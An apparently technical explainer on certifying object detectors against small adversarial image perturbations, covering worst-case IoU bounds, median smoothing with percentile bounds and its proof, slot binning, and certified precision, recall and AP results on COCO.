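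Small objects are common in the runway images used to test these methods. If the smallest runway that Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues tested had a square box, its sides would be about 8.4 pixels long, and a certificate at 0.5 would require every edge to stay within 1.2 pixels of its true position. They also tested a network that locates handwritten digits, but describe the runways as harder because their boxes vary in size, while the digits' true boxes are all 28 by 28 pixels. Brückner and colleagues had to crop the images for their smaller YOLOv3 model, which takes 64 by 64 pixel inputs, so that every runway was at least 10 pixels in size. Their results for that model therefore do not cover runways that appear smaller in the input, whose boxes could move even less.

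### Boxes built from anchors

The networks that Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues tested output the corner coordinates directly. Anchor-based detectors such as YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector) output four offsets for each anchor. One formula converts the offsets into the box's centre, width and height. In YOLOv2, for example, the width is the anchor's width multiplied by e to the power of an offset. A second formula subtracts half the width from the centre to find the left edge and adds it to find the right edge. It finds the top and bottom edges the same way, using the height.

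The first conversion loses nothing when applied to ranges, because the centre's two coordinates, the width and the height each depend on one offset and increase with it. The second loses information because each edge depends on both the centre's position and the box's size. Suppose the centre of the pedestrian's box can move 5 pixels to either side and its width can be anything from 90 to 110. The left edge then lies between −10 and 10 and the right edge between 90 and 110, as before. If the same limits apply vertically, checking the 16 corner boxes gives 0.64 again. But that figure comes from a box 80 pixels wide, and the width never falls below 90, so the true worst case is 0.81.

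Brückner and colleagues avoid this loss with a change of variables. They show that the conversion from offsets to corners is one-to-one for all three detectors, so they can reverse it and write the limits on the offsets as limits on the edges. The sum of the left and right coordinates must be between 90 and 110 (twice the lowest and highest centre), and the right coordinate minus the left must also be between 90 and 110 (the lowest and highest width). On a graph with the left edge on one axis and the right edge on the other, separate ranges for the two edges form a square. The new limits form a tilted square inside it with half the area.

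The 16-corner rule does not work for the tilted square, since moving one edge to the end of its range may force the other to move too. Brückner and colleagues instead list every point where the highest or lowest IoU could occur. Inside the region, an edge that is away from its true position can always be moved slightly to raise or lower the IoU. The highest and lowest values can therefore occur only on the region's borders or where an edge lines up with the true edge, because the slope of IoU changes abruptly there. Along a border, between two such points, IoU either steadily rises, steadily falls or stays constant, as when a box 90 pixels wide slides from side to side within the pedestrian's box.

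For the two horizontal coordinates, this leaves 13 points to check: the four corners of the tilted square, eight points where its borders may meet a true edge, and the true position itself. The vertical coordinates have another 13, which makes 13 × 13 = 169 combinations for every network. The algorithm discards any that fall outside the limits or do not form a valid box, then takes the lowest and highest IoU of the rest. Brückner and colleagues also correct some typographical errors in the derivatives that Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues published.

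To measure the benefit, they recorded about 54,000 pairs of IoU bounds for an SSD runway detector under small brightness changes. The gap between the lower and upper bounds was 51% to 65% smaller than with their reimplementation of the method of Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues.

Total verification performance was nevertheless similar, because the verifier can make up for looser bounds by splitting the problem into more branches. At a brightness strength of 0.05, the tighter bounds reduced the number of branches over 50 SSD images by 3.6%, from 1,236 to 1,192. The mean time per image rose from 390 to 405 seconds because the tighter bounds take longer to compute in each branch. For SSD and YOLOv2 at strengths up to 0.5, the mean time changed by at most 5.4% in either direction. The tighter method should help more when a tool makes a single pass, since it can't split the cases that wide bounds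 leave undecided.

### Edges that move together

A perturbation can move several coordinates together, but separate ranges for each coordinate don't capture how they move together. Suppose a change in lighting slides the pedestrian's 100-pixel-wide box sideways by up to 30 pixels without changing its size. Its IoU never falls below 70/130, or 0.54, so it meets a threshold of 0.5. Separate ranges for the left and right edges also allow a box only 40 pixels wide, with an IoU of 0.40, so the certificate fails. Ranges for the centre and width give the correct bound of 0.54, because only the centre moves.

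The change of variables does not recover every such link. Suppose perturbations can make the box up to 20 pixels narrower or up to 20 pixels shorter, but never both. The true worst-case overlap is 0.80. Brückner and colleagues bound the width and height separately, so their method would also allow an 80-by-80 box and return a bound of 0.64.

A requirement can also be joint or separate. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) studies a network that marks 23 keypoints on a parked aircraft, from which a second program calculates the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera. Earlier methods checked each keypoint against its own tolerance. Luo and Liu convert the acceptable error in position and orientation into joint limits on all 46 coordinates, which allow a larger error in one keypoint when the others compensate. The network produces a likelihood map for each keypoint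 and places the keypoint at the map's peak. The method computes a set containing every map the perturbed images can produce, then uses a solver to search the set for maps whose peaks break the joint limits. If there are none, the network is robust to those perturbations.

In one test, Luo and Liu pasted an object such as a person or a vehicle into the background and tried to verify all blends of the original and altered images. With the tolerance at half its standard value, the joint method verified 196 of 198 images and the separate method verified none. At the full tolerance, the joint method verified 199 of 200 and the separate method 95. The joint method is weaker at strict tolerances. At a tenth of the standard value, it verified only 10 of 97 images, although random sampling found no failure in 86 of them. Luo and Liu attribute this gap to the computed set of maps, which is larger than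 the set the network can produce. The joint method can also be slower. When four objects overlapped the aircraft, it took an average of 231 seconds at the full tolerance, against 66 for the separate method.

IoU is already a joint requirement because it depends on all four edges. An equivalent of the older keypoint methods would set a separate tolerance for each edge. To guarantee an IoU of 0.5 for the pedestrian, that tolerance could be at most 14.6 pixels, which would reject the 30-pixel drift even though it meets the IoU requirement. A box has only four coordinates, so joint limits may well help less than they do for 23 keypoints.

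Another way to limit the edges jointly is to build an L-Lipschitz network, in which the l2 norm of the change in output is at most L times the l2 norm of the change in input. If this kept the l2 norm of the movements of the pedestrian's four edges to at most 10 pixels, they could not all move by 10. In the worst case each would move inwards by 5, and the IoU would be 0.81. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) constrain most of an SSD detector in this way but leave the part that predicts box offsets unconstrained. They consider it an open question how well Lipschitz networks can learn to predict continuous quantities. Their detector resists attacks better in tests, but its design sets no limit on how far a box can move.

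When the ranges are statistical, treating coordinates separately also lowers confidence in the result. Conformal prediction uses labelled images to put a range around each predicted coordinate that contains the true coordinate with a chosen probability. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) allows an error rate of α for each coordinate, which guarantees only 1 − 4α for the whole box, because the four ranges may fail on different images. An error rate of 5% per coordinate guarantees 80% for the box. Guaranteeing 95% requires an error rate of 1.25% per coordinate, which widens the ranges and lowers the worst-case IoU. Error rates also add up this way when a method estimates the four ranges separately from noisy copies of an image.

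## Median smoothing for box coordinates

Bound propagation can supply the coordinate ranges needed to compute a worst-case IoU, but only for fairly small networks, while randomized smoothing can supply them for a smoothed detector of any size. Chiang and colleagues derive the ranges for one real number at a time, so this section follows a single coordinate, the right edge of the pedestrian's box. It assumes that every noisy copy of the image gives exactly one value for that edge. The next section covers the sorting and binning needed to match boxes between copies.

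Suppose the image measures 416 by 416 pixels, a common input size for YOLO detectors, so the edge lies between 0 and 416. The noise has strength σ = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, and the certificate should cover every perturbation with an l2 norm below ε = 0.36. Chiang and colleagues use both values in their main experiments. Most of the results below depend on the ratio ε/σ, which is 1.44.

### Why averaging fails

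The obvious way to combine the noisy predictions is to average them. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved a limit on how far such an average can move. If a function takes values between 0 and 1, and m(x) is its average over noisy copies of the image x, then σΦ⁻¹(m(x)) is 1-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by no more than the l2 norm of the change to the image.

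To apply this property, Chiang and colleagues rescale the coordinate to lie between 0 and 1. The average of 208 becomes 0.5, and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0. A perturbation of size 0.36 can move this value anywhere between −1.44 and 1.44. Applying Φ to these limits gives 0.075 and 0.925, and multiplying by 416 gives 31 and 385, so the certified range for the edge covers most of the image.

The bound is this wide because it has to hold for the worst detector with an average of 208. That detector puts the edge at 0 on half of the noisy copies and at 416 on the other half, and a small perturbation of the image can raise the share at 416 to 92.5%. A good detector that always puts the edge within a few pixels of 208 has the same average, so it gets the same bound. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example for classifiers. If every noisy copy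 gives the top class a score of 0.55, no perturbation can change the average. A method that uses only the average still has to allow for scores of 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest, so with σ = 0.25 it can guarantee an average above 0.5 only up to a radius of 0.03.

The bound also depends on the edge's position. With an average of 20 instead of 208, the same calculation gives a range from 0.4 to 171, about half as wide. Chiang and colleagues point out that boxes in the middle of the image therefore get the weakest protection. The method gives no bound if the output has no upper limit, as with YOLO's exponential formula for width, unless the program clips the box to the image.

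### Percentiles instead of the mean

Chiang and colleagues replace the average with the median. More generally, let h_p(x) be the p-th percentile of the noisy predictions, the value with a share p of them at or below it. The smoothed detector outputs the median, h₀.₅(x). Their lemma states that, for every perturbation δ with an l2 norm below ε,

h_a(x) ≤ h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x), where a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

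The percentiles on the left and right come from the original image, so anyone can estimate them without searching for attacks. For the median, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, so a = Φ(−1.44) = 0.075 and b = Φ(1.44) = 0.925. The median under attack must lie between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the predictions on the original image.

This range is narrower when the noisy predictions agree more closely. If they follow a normal distribution around 208 with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the two percentiles are 1.44 × 3 = 4.3 pixels either side of the median, at 203.7 and 212.3. If all four edges vary this much and the median box matches the true one, the worst-case IoU is 0.83 for the 100-pixel pedestrian but only 0.32 for a 20-pixel one.

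A few wild predictions barely affect the certificate. Suppose 1% of the noisy copies put the edge 200 pixels too far right, perhaps because the detector has found another object there. The upper bound rises from 4.3 to 4.5 pixels above 208. If the share is 10%, the 92.5th percentile falls among the wild predictions and the upper bound jumps by about 200 pixels. This jump happens once the share reaches about 7.5%, although the median would not jump until nearly 50% of the predictions were wrong in the same direction.

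The median of a single coordinate is also a value that the detector could have produced, whereas a mean can fall between two objects and match neither. Chiang and colleagues take the median of each coordinate separately, so this advantage does not carry over to a whole box, although they count it as an advantage for boxes too. Suppose the detector places the left and right edges at 0 and 100, 10 and 90, and 20 and 110 on three noisy copies of an image. The medians are 10 and 100, a combination that the detector did not produce on any copy. However, the median left edge can never be to the right of the median right edge, because the two edges are in the correct order on every copy.

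Percentiles need a careful definition when many predictions are identical. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Chiang and colleagues noticed that the submitted definition failed for a detector that always outputs 0. It defined the percentile as the largest y such that at most a share p of predictions are at or below y. Every negative number qualifies but 0 does not, so there is no largest y. The published version uses the supremum, the smallest number that no qualifying y exceeds, which is 0 here. This matters because class labels are whole numbers, and many noisy copies of an image get exactly the same label.

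### The proof

Let t be the 92.5th percentile on the original image, 212.3 in the example. The aim is to prove that the median on the attacked image is at most t.

The main step is to replace the predicted coordinate with an indicator function, which is 1 if the coordinate is at most t and 0 otherwise. The indicator's average over the noise, s(x), is the share of noisy predictions at or below t. Because of how t was chosen, s(x) is at least 0.925 on the original image.

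An average of ones and zeros lies between 0 and 1, so the 1-Lipschitz property applies without any rescaling, and it no longer matters that coordinates run up to 416. After division by σ, the property gives

Φ⁻¹(s(x + δ)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(s(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ ≥ 1.44 − 1.44 = 0.

So s(x + δ) is at least Φ(0), which is 0.5. At least half of the noisy predictions on the attacked image are therefore at or below t, so their median is too. A symmetric argument proves the lower bound, and starting from a general p instead of 0.5 gives the formulas for a and b.

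Salman and colleagues prove the 1-Lipschitz property by finding the steepest slope that a smoothed function can have. In any direction, the slope is proportional to the average of the original function's value multiplied by the noise in that direction. Among functions with values between 0 and 1 and a fixed average s, the slope is greatest for the function from the classifier proof that is 0 on the near side of a flat boundary and 1 on the far side. For any other function, moving some of its value from a nearer point to a farther one would keep the average the same and make the slope steeper. The greatest slope is the height of the bell curve at Φ⁻¹(s), divided by σ. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at s is 1 divided by the same height, so the heights cancel when the two slopes are multiplied, and Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed function has a slope of at most 1/σ.

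The lemma cannot be improved without more information about the detector. If the predicted edge moves steadily to the right as the image changes in the direction of δ, and no other change affects it, the median under attack reaches exactly the 92.5th percentile. Real detectors are unlikely to behave this way because their predictions vary with noise in many directions, so the median may move much less.

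### Better bounds for the mean

The mean does better when a method uses more than the output range. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, use the variance C of the noisy predictions. From their formula for the certified radius, the mean can move by at most

√C × √(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1).

For a standard deviation of 3 pixels, this is 7.9 pixels either way, far better than the range-only bound's 177 pixels but nearly twice the median's 4.3. Zhang and Frank also derive a bound that uses the gradient, the rate at which the smoothed output changes with the image. In this example, it lies between 4.3 and 7.9 pixels, depending on the gradient, and equals 4.3 when the coordinate is a linear function of the image. They tested the method on predicting the rotation angle of handwritten digits, not on box coordinates, and found that using the gradient gave significantly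 larger certified radii than the previous best method.

A few predictions that are far off can greatly increase the variance. If the predictions for 1% of the copies are off by 200 pixels, the standard deviation rises from 3 to 20 pixels and the variance bound rises from 7.9 to 53, while the median's bounds stay within 4.5 pixels of 208.

Kumar and colleagues use the whole distribution of outputs to bound a mean. If that distribution were known exactly, their method would also give about 4.3 pixels in the normal example. With 2,000 samples and 99.999% confidence, however, the inequality they use leaves up to 5.5% of the distribution unaccounted for at the top. The bound has to allow for those predictions being at 416 and for an attack raising their share to 44%, which would move the mean by more than 80 pixels. They designed the method for confidence scores between 0 and 1, where an unseen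 value can differ from the others by at most 1. Percentiles avoid the problem because the most extreme 7.5% of predictions on each side can take any value without affecting the bound.

### Estimating the percentiles from 2,000 samples

To estimate the percentiles, Chiang and colleagues run the detector on n = 2,000 noisy copies and sort the values of the coordinate from smallest to largest. The q-th value in the sorted list, K_q, is called the q-th order statistic. The 1,850th value is a natural estimate of the 92.5th percentile, but it is too low about half of the time, so a sound upper bound has to use a later value.

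The binomial formula shows how much later. Each sample has a probability b = 0.925 of falling below the true percentile (ignoring ties), and K_q is too low only if at least q samples do so. The probability that K_q is high enough is therefore

Σ C(n, i) bⁱ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to q − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from n. For 99.999% confidence, the smallest suitable q is 1,899. By symmetry, the lower bound uses the 102nd value. (The formula printed in the paper sums from 1 to q, which is off by one and would give 1,898.) In the normal example, these ranks put the bounds about 4.9 pixels from the median instead of 4.3, so sampling costs 0.6 pixels.

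A finite bound at this confidence requires at least 148 samples. With n samples, even the largest value is below the 92.5th percentile with probability 0.925ⁿ, which exceeds 0.001% for any smaller n. A larger radius needs more extreme percentiles and therefore more samples. With 2,000 samples and σ = 0.25, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.63, however stable the detector is. Cohen and colleagues found the same limit for classifiers, where certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 samples.

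The 99.999% is the probability that the random noise samples produce correct bounds. If they do, the bounds hold for every perturbation below the radius, including one chosen by an attacker.

The certificate covers the exact median on the attacked image, but a deployed detector can only estimate that median from new samples. If an attacker finds a perturbation that leaves barely half of the predictions within the bound, the sampled median would fall outside it nearly half of the time. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar weakness in smoothed classifiers and suggest certifying a margin. For the median, that could mean bounding the 55th percentile under attack instead of the 50th. The upper bound would then use the 94.1st percentile on the original image, which is 4.7 pixels from the median there before the allowance for sampling. A median of 2,000 new samples would exceed this bound less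 than once in 100,000 attempts.

Running the detector 2,000 times for each image takes a lot of computation. Lébé and colleagues consider median smoothing attractive because it certifies the boxes themselves, but hard to deploy where detection has to be fast. A system can use fewer samples for an ordinary prediction than for a certificate. With 100 samples and a spread of 3 pixels, the sampled median typically differs from the exact one by about 0.4 pixels.

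### Confidence across many coordinates and boxes

Each bound has a 0.001% chance of being wrong. A box has four coordinates with two bounds each, and Chiang and colleagues treat the class label as a fifth coordinate, making ten bounds in total. At worst these chances add up, as in conformal prediction (the union bound), so all ten bounds hold together with at least 99.99% confidence. For 100 boxes, there are 1,000 bounds, which hold together with at least 99% confidence.

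The rule does not require the errors to be independent, so the same 2,000 noisy copies can be used for every coordinate. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) reuses samples this way to certify a class for every pixel of an image.

To restore the joint confidence, a method can divide the permitted error by the number of bounds. Fischer and colleagues consider this impractical for segmentation, where one 416 by 416 image has 173,056 pixels to certify. It is much more practical for a detector with a short list of boxes. Keeping 99.999% confidence across 1,000 bounds raises the upper rank from 1,899 to 1,913, which widens the normal example from 4.9 to 5.1 pixels.

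Chiang and colleagues evaluate 5,000 images. With ten boxes per image, that would make 500,000 bounds, of which up to five could be expected to be wrong. These errors would hardly change an average over the test set, but the 99.999% confidence applies to each bound separately, not to every certificate in the test set being correct.

### What a radius of 0.36 allows

A colour image of 416 by 416 pixels contains 519,168 values. A perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.36, spread evenly across them, changes each value by 0.0005, or about 0.13 of one grey level (brightness step). An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so it could not record such a change.

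An attacker can concentrate the same total on fewer values:

| Part of the image changed | Values changed | Grey levels per value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 519,168 | 0.13 |
| The pedestrian's 100 by 100 box | 30,000 | 0.53 |
| A patch of 10 by 10 pixels | 300 | 5.3 |
| One pixel | 3 | 53 |
| One colour value of one pixel | 1 | 92 |

Many ordinary changes exceed this limit. Brightening the whole image by one grey level has an l2 norm of 2.8, almost eight times the radius. A sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels that changes each value by 100 levels has a norm of 13.6.

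The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.25, it typically alters each value by tens of grey levels, and its total l2 norm is about 180, or 500 times the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues say that the large random changes drown out the small adversarial ones. The base detector therefore has to find the pedestrian in heavily speckled images, even though the adversarial changes are too small to see.

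### Choosing the noise level

More noise lowers the ratio ε/σ, which tightens the bounds by letting the certificate use percentiles closer to the median. It also makes the image harder to read, which loosens the bounds by spreading out the predictions. If the predictions are normally distributed, each bound's distance from the median is their spread multiplied by ε/σ, so more noise helps only if the spread grows more slowly than σ. The table keeps the radius at 0.36 and the confidence at 99.999% for each bound.

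| Noise σ | ε/σ | Percentiles used | Minimum number of samples | Spread that gives ±4.3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.60 | 0.016 and 99.984 | About 72,000 | 1.2 pixels |
| 0.25 | 1.44 | 7.5 and 92.5 | 148 | 3 pixels |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 23.6 and 76.4 | 43 | 6 pixels |
| 1.00 | 0.36 | 35.9 and 64.1 | 26 | 12 pixels |

If the coordinate were a linear function of the pixel values, the spread would grow in proportion to σ, and every noise level would give the same bound. A real detector departs from this at very low and very high noise. With very little noise, the certificate depends on the rarest predictions and needs a huge number of samples. With too much, the detector misses the object on some noisy copies. At σ = 0.25, one of the bounds can become useless once the detector misses the object on more than 7.5% of copies. This threshold rises with σ, but the detector also misses the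 object more often.

Adding more noise also lowers accuracy on unattacked images. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the smoothed classifier's accuracy on these images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.50 and 44% at 1.00. At a radius of 3.0, the heaviest noise still certified the most images, 12%. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images, whereas Chiang and colleagues use detectors trained on clean ones and remove most of the noise with a separate network before detection.

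Larger images can withstand more noise. Cohen and colleagues show that an object can remain recognisable at 224 by 224 pixels under noise that obscures it at 56 by 56. If an image doubles in height and width, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ and the certified radius can both double. But the same visible perturbation has twice the l2 norm at the higher resolution, so the larger radius corresponds to the same change per pixel.

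The lemma applies to any network that outputs a number. *FS-IQA* (2025) describes a method that uses median smoothing to certify a lower and upper bound on each score from a network that rates image quality. Such a network returns one score per image, so its noisy outputs, unlike a detector's boxes, need no matching.

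## Building and scoring a smoothed detector

The median bounds apply to a single number computed from each noisy copy of the image, but a detector outputs a list whose length and order vary between copies. Chiang and colleagues therefore convert each list into a vector with a fixed layout, then compute the median and its bounds for each entry.

### From lists to slots

The vector is a row of slots, each with room for one box: four coordinates and a class label. For each image, the procedure is:

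1. Make 2,000 copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to each.
2. Pass each copy through a denoiser, a separate network that removes most of the noise.
3. Run the whole detector on each copy, including the confidence threshold and suppression.
4. Sort each copy's final boxes into bins by class, by location or by both. For location, divide the image into 3 by 3 cells and use the cell that contains the box's centre.
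5. Put the boxes in each bin in order and assign the first to slot 1, the second to slot 2 and so on.
6. Fill the remaining slots with infinity.
7. For each entry of the vector, sort the 2,000 values and read off the median, the 102nd value and the 1,899th value.

The medians are the smoothed detector's output. The other two values bound each entry under any perturbation with an l2 norm below 0.36.

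This approach avoids analyzing suppression because each copy's list has already been through NMS. However, it does not run NMS again on the medians, so two slots can hold heavily overlapping boxes.

Chiang and colleagues used a denoiser already trained for σ = 0.25, so they did not have to retrain the detector on noisy images. The proof still holds because the percentile bound applies to any function of the noisy image, including a denoiser followed by a detector.

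For step 5, they tried sorting the boxes either by objectness score or by the position of their centres. For position, they sort vertically and then horizontally. They found this important because an object's horizontal position seems to be more informative than its vertical one.

### What an empty slot means

Infinity is larger than any coordinate, so copies with an empty slot go to the end of the sorted list. The number of copies that fill a slot therefore determines which of its three values are finite.

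| Copies that fill the slot | 102nd value | Median | 1,899th value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 101 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | No box, and none can appear |
| 102 to 999 | Finite | Infinite | Infinite | No box, but one may appear |
| 1,000 to 1,898 | Finite | Finite | Infinite | A box, but it may vanish |
| 1,899 to 2,000 | Finite | Finite | Finite | A box that cannot vanish |

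An object needs a box in its slot on at least 1,899 of the 2,000 copies, or about 95%, to have any chance of a certificate. The exact percentile would require only 92.5%, but the threshold is higher to allow for sampling error.

The rule for false detections is just as strict. If the detector puts a box on the lamp post in 6% of the noisy copies, the smoothed detector does not report that box on the original photograph, but the certificate must still count it as one an attacker might produce.

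A finite upper bound means only that the slot will not become empty. The worst-case IoU determines whether its box still covers the object.

### When the slots do not line up

Suppose the procedure orders the boxes from left to right without using bins. The pedestrian normally takes slot 1 and the car slot 2. On 10% of the copies, a false box appears on the lamp post at the far left, which moves the pedestrian to slot 2 and the car to slot 3. The lower bounds for slot 1 then come from the false box, and if that box lies entirely to the pedestrian's left, the worst-case IoU is zero. The pedestrian gets no certificate, even if the detector found her in exactly the same place on all 2,000 copies.

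Bins limit this damage. If the false box is labeled "traffic light", class bins keep it out of the pedestrian's slot. If it is labeled "pedestrian", location bins can still separate the two boxes.

Misalignment can also corrupt the smoothed detector's output when there is no attack. Suppose a person, a car and a dog have similar objectness scores, and each comes first on a third of the copies. With no bins and sorting by objectness, slot 1 receives all three. The procedure takes the median of each column separately:

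| Box in slot 1 | Left | Top | Right | Bottom | Class number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 200 | 60 | 260 | 300 | 0 |
| Car | 20 | 180 | 240 | 290 | 2 |
| Dog | 300 | 230 | 390 | 310 | 16 |
| Median | 200 | 180 | 260 | 300 | 2 |

The result is a box around the lower half of the person with the label "car".

Location bins also cause problems at the grid lines. If the centre of a box varies by 3 pixels (one standard deviation) between noisy copies, it must be at least 5 pixels from a grid line to fall in the same cell in 95% of the copies. An object centred where four cells meet would fall in each cell in about a quarter of the copies. All four medians would then be infinite, and the smoothed detector would report nothing, even though the base detector found the object in every copy.

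### Labels as a fifth coordinate

The vector stores the label as a class number, and Chiang and colleagues certify it only if its lower and upper bounds are equal. For the bounds to be equal, at most 101 copies can give a lower class number, and at most 101 can give a higher one or no box.

The numbering of classes is arbitrary, but it affects the result. If "person" is 0, "bicycle" is 1 and "car" is 2, a bicycle keeps its certified label when the detector labels it a person in 100 copies and a car in another 100. It loses the certificate when the detector labels it a car in 110 copies and a person in none, even though fewer labels are wrong.

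With class bins, every box in a bin has the same label, so confusion between classes produces empty slots. If the detector labels a van "car" on 60% of the copies and "truck" on 40%, the certificate allows for the car to vanish and a truck to appear.

### Certified recall, precision and average precision

A box is certifiably correct if its label is certified and its worst-case IoU with the ground-truth box is above 0.5. Chiang and colleagues then define:

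certified recall = certifiably correct boxes / real objects

certified precision = certifiably correct boxes / largest possible number of boxes

The largest possible number of boxes has to include every slot with a finite lower bound, since each might hold a box under some perturbation. (The paper calls these entries "certifiably non-empty", which would more naturally describe slots that cannot become empty. Counting only those would not give an upper limit.)

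If a smoothed detector reports three correct boxes in an image with four pedestrians, its ordinary recall is 3/4 and its precision is 3/3. Suppose two of those boxes are certifiably correct, but the third may vanish and two empty slots may fill. Certified recall is then 2/4, and certified precision is 2/5 because up to five boxes might appear. The certified precision assumes that an attacker can fill both empty slots while also spoiling the third box, which may be impossible with a single perturbation.

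Average precision needs recall and precision at many thresholds, but the vector has no entry for a box's score. Changing the objectness threshold also changes which boxes enter the slots, so each threshold creates a different smoothed detector. Chiang and colleagues therefore evaluated five thresholds and used the area under the resulting steps as a lower bound. Their best configuration, which uses both kinds of bin and sorts by location, gave these results on COCO:

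| Objectness threshold | Recall | Precision | Certified recall | Certified precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20.87% | 91.93% | 11.44% | 29.73% |
| 0.6 | 25.30% | 87.33% | 13.32% | 25.87% |
| 0.4 | 29.23% | 81.72% | 14.36% | 21.29% |
| 0.2 | 34.22% | 71.90% | 15.02% | 15.11% |
| 0.1 | 37.85% | 60.31% | 14.71% | 10.14% |

The first step contributes 11.44% × 29.73%, or 3.40 percentage points. The next three add 0.49, 0.22 and 0.10, for a certified AP of 4.21%. Certified recall falls slightly at the lowest threshold, and the paper's figure of 4.18% for this configuration matches a calculation that subtracts area for this drop. A valid lower bound does not require the subtraction, which has a larger effect in weaker configurations. Without bins, the subtraction reduces the certified AP from 1.45% to the published 1.24%.

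### Results on COCO

On the 5,000 COCO images, smoothing reduced YOLOv3's AP from 48.66% to about 32% with no attack, and the certified AP was about 4.2%. Some of the drop to 32% may come from the scoring, because the five steps do not count recall above 37.85%. Chiang and colleagues do not say whether they scored the base detector the same way.

At a threshold of 0.8, the smoothed detector reports about 23 boxes for every 100 real objects, and 21 of them are correct. Under attack, the certificate guarantees at least 11 correct boxes and at most 38 boxes in total. The highest certified recall in any configuration was 16.04%, so at least five in six objects had no certificate.

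The next table shows how much the bins and the denoiser contribute when the boxes are in order of location.

| Bins | AP, denoiser | Certified AP, denoiser | AP, no denoiser | Certified AP, no denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.51% | 1.24% | 5.85% | 0.14% |
| Class | 29.75% | 3.32% | 8.58% | 0.32% |
| Location | 28.90% | 2.67% | 8.03% | 0.32% |
| Both | 32.04% | 4.18% | 9.49% | 0.44% |

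Removing the denoiser does the most harm, but the arrangement of the boxes also has a large effect. With the denoiser, sorting by objectness without bins gives an AP of 17.60%, compared with 32.04% for the best arrangement. Both use the same detector and noise level, so the difference of more than 14 points comes from how the procedure assigns boxes to slots.

Sorting by location gave a higher ordinary AP than sorting by objectness with every choice of bins, but not always a higher certified AP. With location bins alone, the certified AP was 2.67% for location sorting and 3.23% for objectness sorting. This may be because sorting by location can put low-scoring boxes ahead of good ones and push the good ones out of their slots, whereas sorting by objectness puts low-scoring boxes at the end of the list. The supplement's results without bins support this explanation. Lowering the threshold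 from 0.8 to 0.1, which admits more low-scoring boxes, cut certified recall from 6.80% to 3.80% with location sorting but raised it from 6.00% to 7.03% with objectness sorting.

Better base detectors did not produce better certificates. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, both two-stage detectors, started at 51.28% and 50.47% AP. Smoothing reduced these scores to 30.53% and 29.89%, and their certified AP was only 1.67% and 1.54%. Most of the difference from YOLOv3 seems to come from boxes that might appear. In one comparison, both two-stage detectors had a certified recall of 10.85%, close to YOLOv3's 11.43%, but a certified precision of about 17.5%, against 29.65% for YOLOv3. Multiplying Mask R-CNN's certified recall by its certified precision gives about 1.9%, which is more than its published certified AP, so subtracting area for backward steps may have penalised the two-stage detectors more.

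### Larger and smaller perturbations

The supplement varies the radius for YOLOv3 on the first 500 images, with an objectness threshold of 0.8. The last two columns of the table below follow from the published figures and the percentile bound with 2,000 samples.

| l2 radius | Certified recall | Certified precision | Possible boxes per 100 objects | Share of copies that must contain the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
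| No attack | 16.07% (ordinary) | 89.30% (ordinary) | 18 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 13.46% | 63.13% | 21 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 10.79% | 41.39% | 26 | 88% |
| 0.36 | 9.10% | 28.86% | 32 | 95% |
| 0.50 | 6.78% | 15.82% | 43 | 99% |

A larger radius lowers both precision and recall because fewer boxes remain certifiably correct, but precision falls much faster because more empty slots also count as possible false appearances. At a radius of 0.50, a slot counts even if a box shows up in it on just 1% of the noisy copies.

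Even at 0.10, the certificate covers most of what the smoothed detector finds, but the detector finds only 16% of the objects. A tighter bound alone could not raise certified recall above 16%, so a practical certificate also needs a detector that performs better under noise.

### The reviewers' objections

The version that Chiang and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, had much more limited experiments. It tested one detector on the first 500 of the 5,000 images and reported neither AP nor running time. One reviewer pointed out that these images might not be a random sample, and warned that the differences between sorting methods, at most about 1.2 percentage points, were smaller than the uncertainty from using so few images. Another considered the certification rates too low for practical use and asked for an attack designed for the smoothed detector. A third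 described much of the work on sorting and binning as tricks specific to object detection.

The researchers replied with results for two more detectors, AP figures and an attack. They also acknowledged that their certified detector was too weak for a meaningful numerical comparison with adversarial training, the usual uncertified defence, which trains a network on attacked images. Two reviewers said they had raised their scores, one on condition that the final version included the full test set, AP and a discussion of speed. According to the meta-review, the reply was critical to the acceptance of the paper by Chiang and colleagues. The published comparisons of sorting and binning have no confidence intervals, but they use all 5,000 images, which answers the main statistical objection, while the table of radii still uses 500.

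### A loose bound or a weak attack

Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an early method that targets a detector's classification stage. The attack took 20 steps, each in a direction estimated from five noisy copies, and reduced the detector's recall by only 1.1%. At a threshold of 0.8, the certificate allows recall to fall from 20.87% to 11.44%. They concluded that their bound is probably quite loose.

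The bound is probably loose. The worst-case IoU assumes that all four edges of a box reach their worst positions together. Certified recall also adds up the worst cases for separate objects, but an attacker must choose one perturbation for the whole image, and a perturbation that hides a pedestrian may not affect the detection of a car. Misaligned slots and the allowance for sampling error loosen the bound further.

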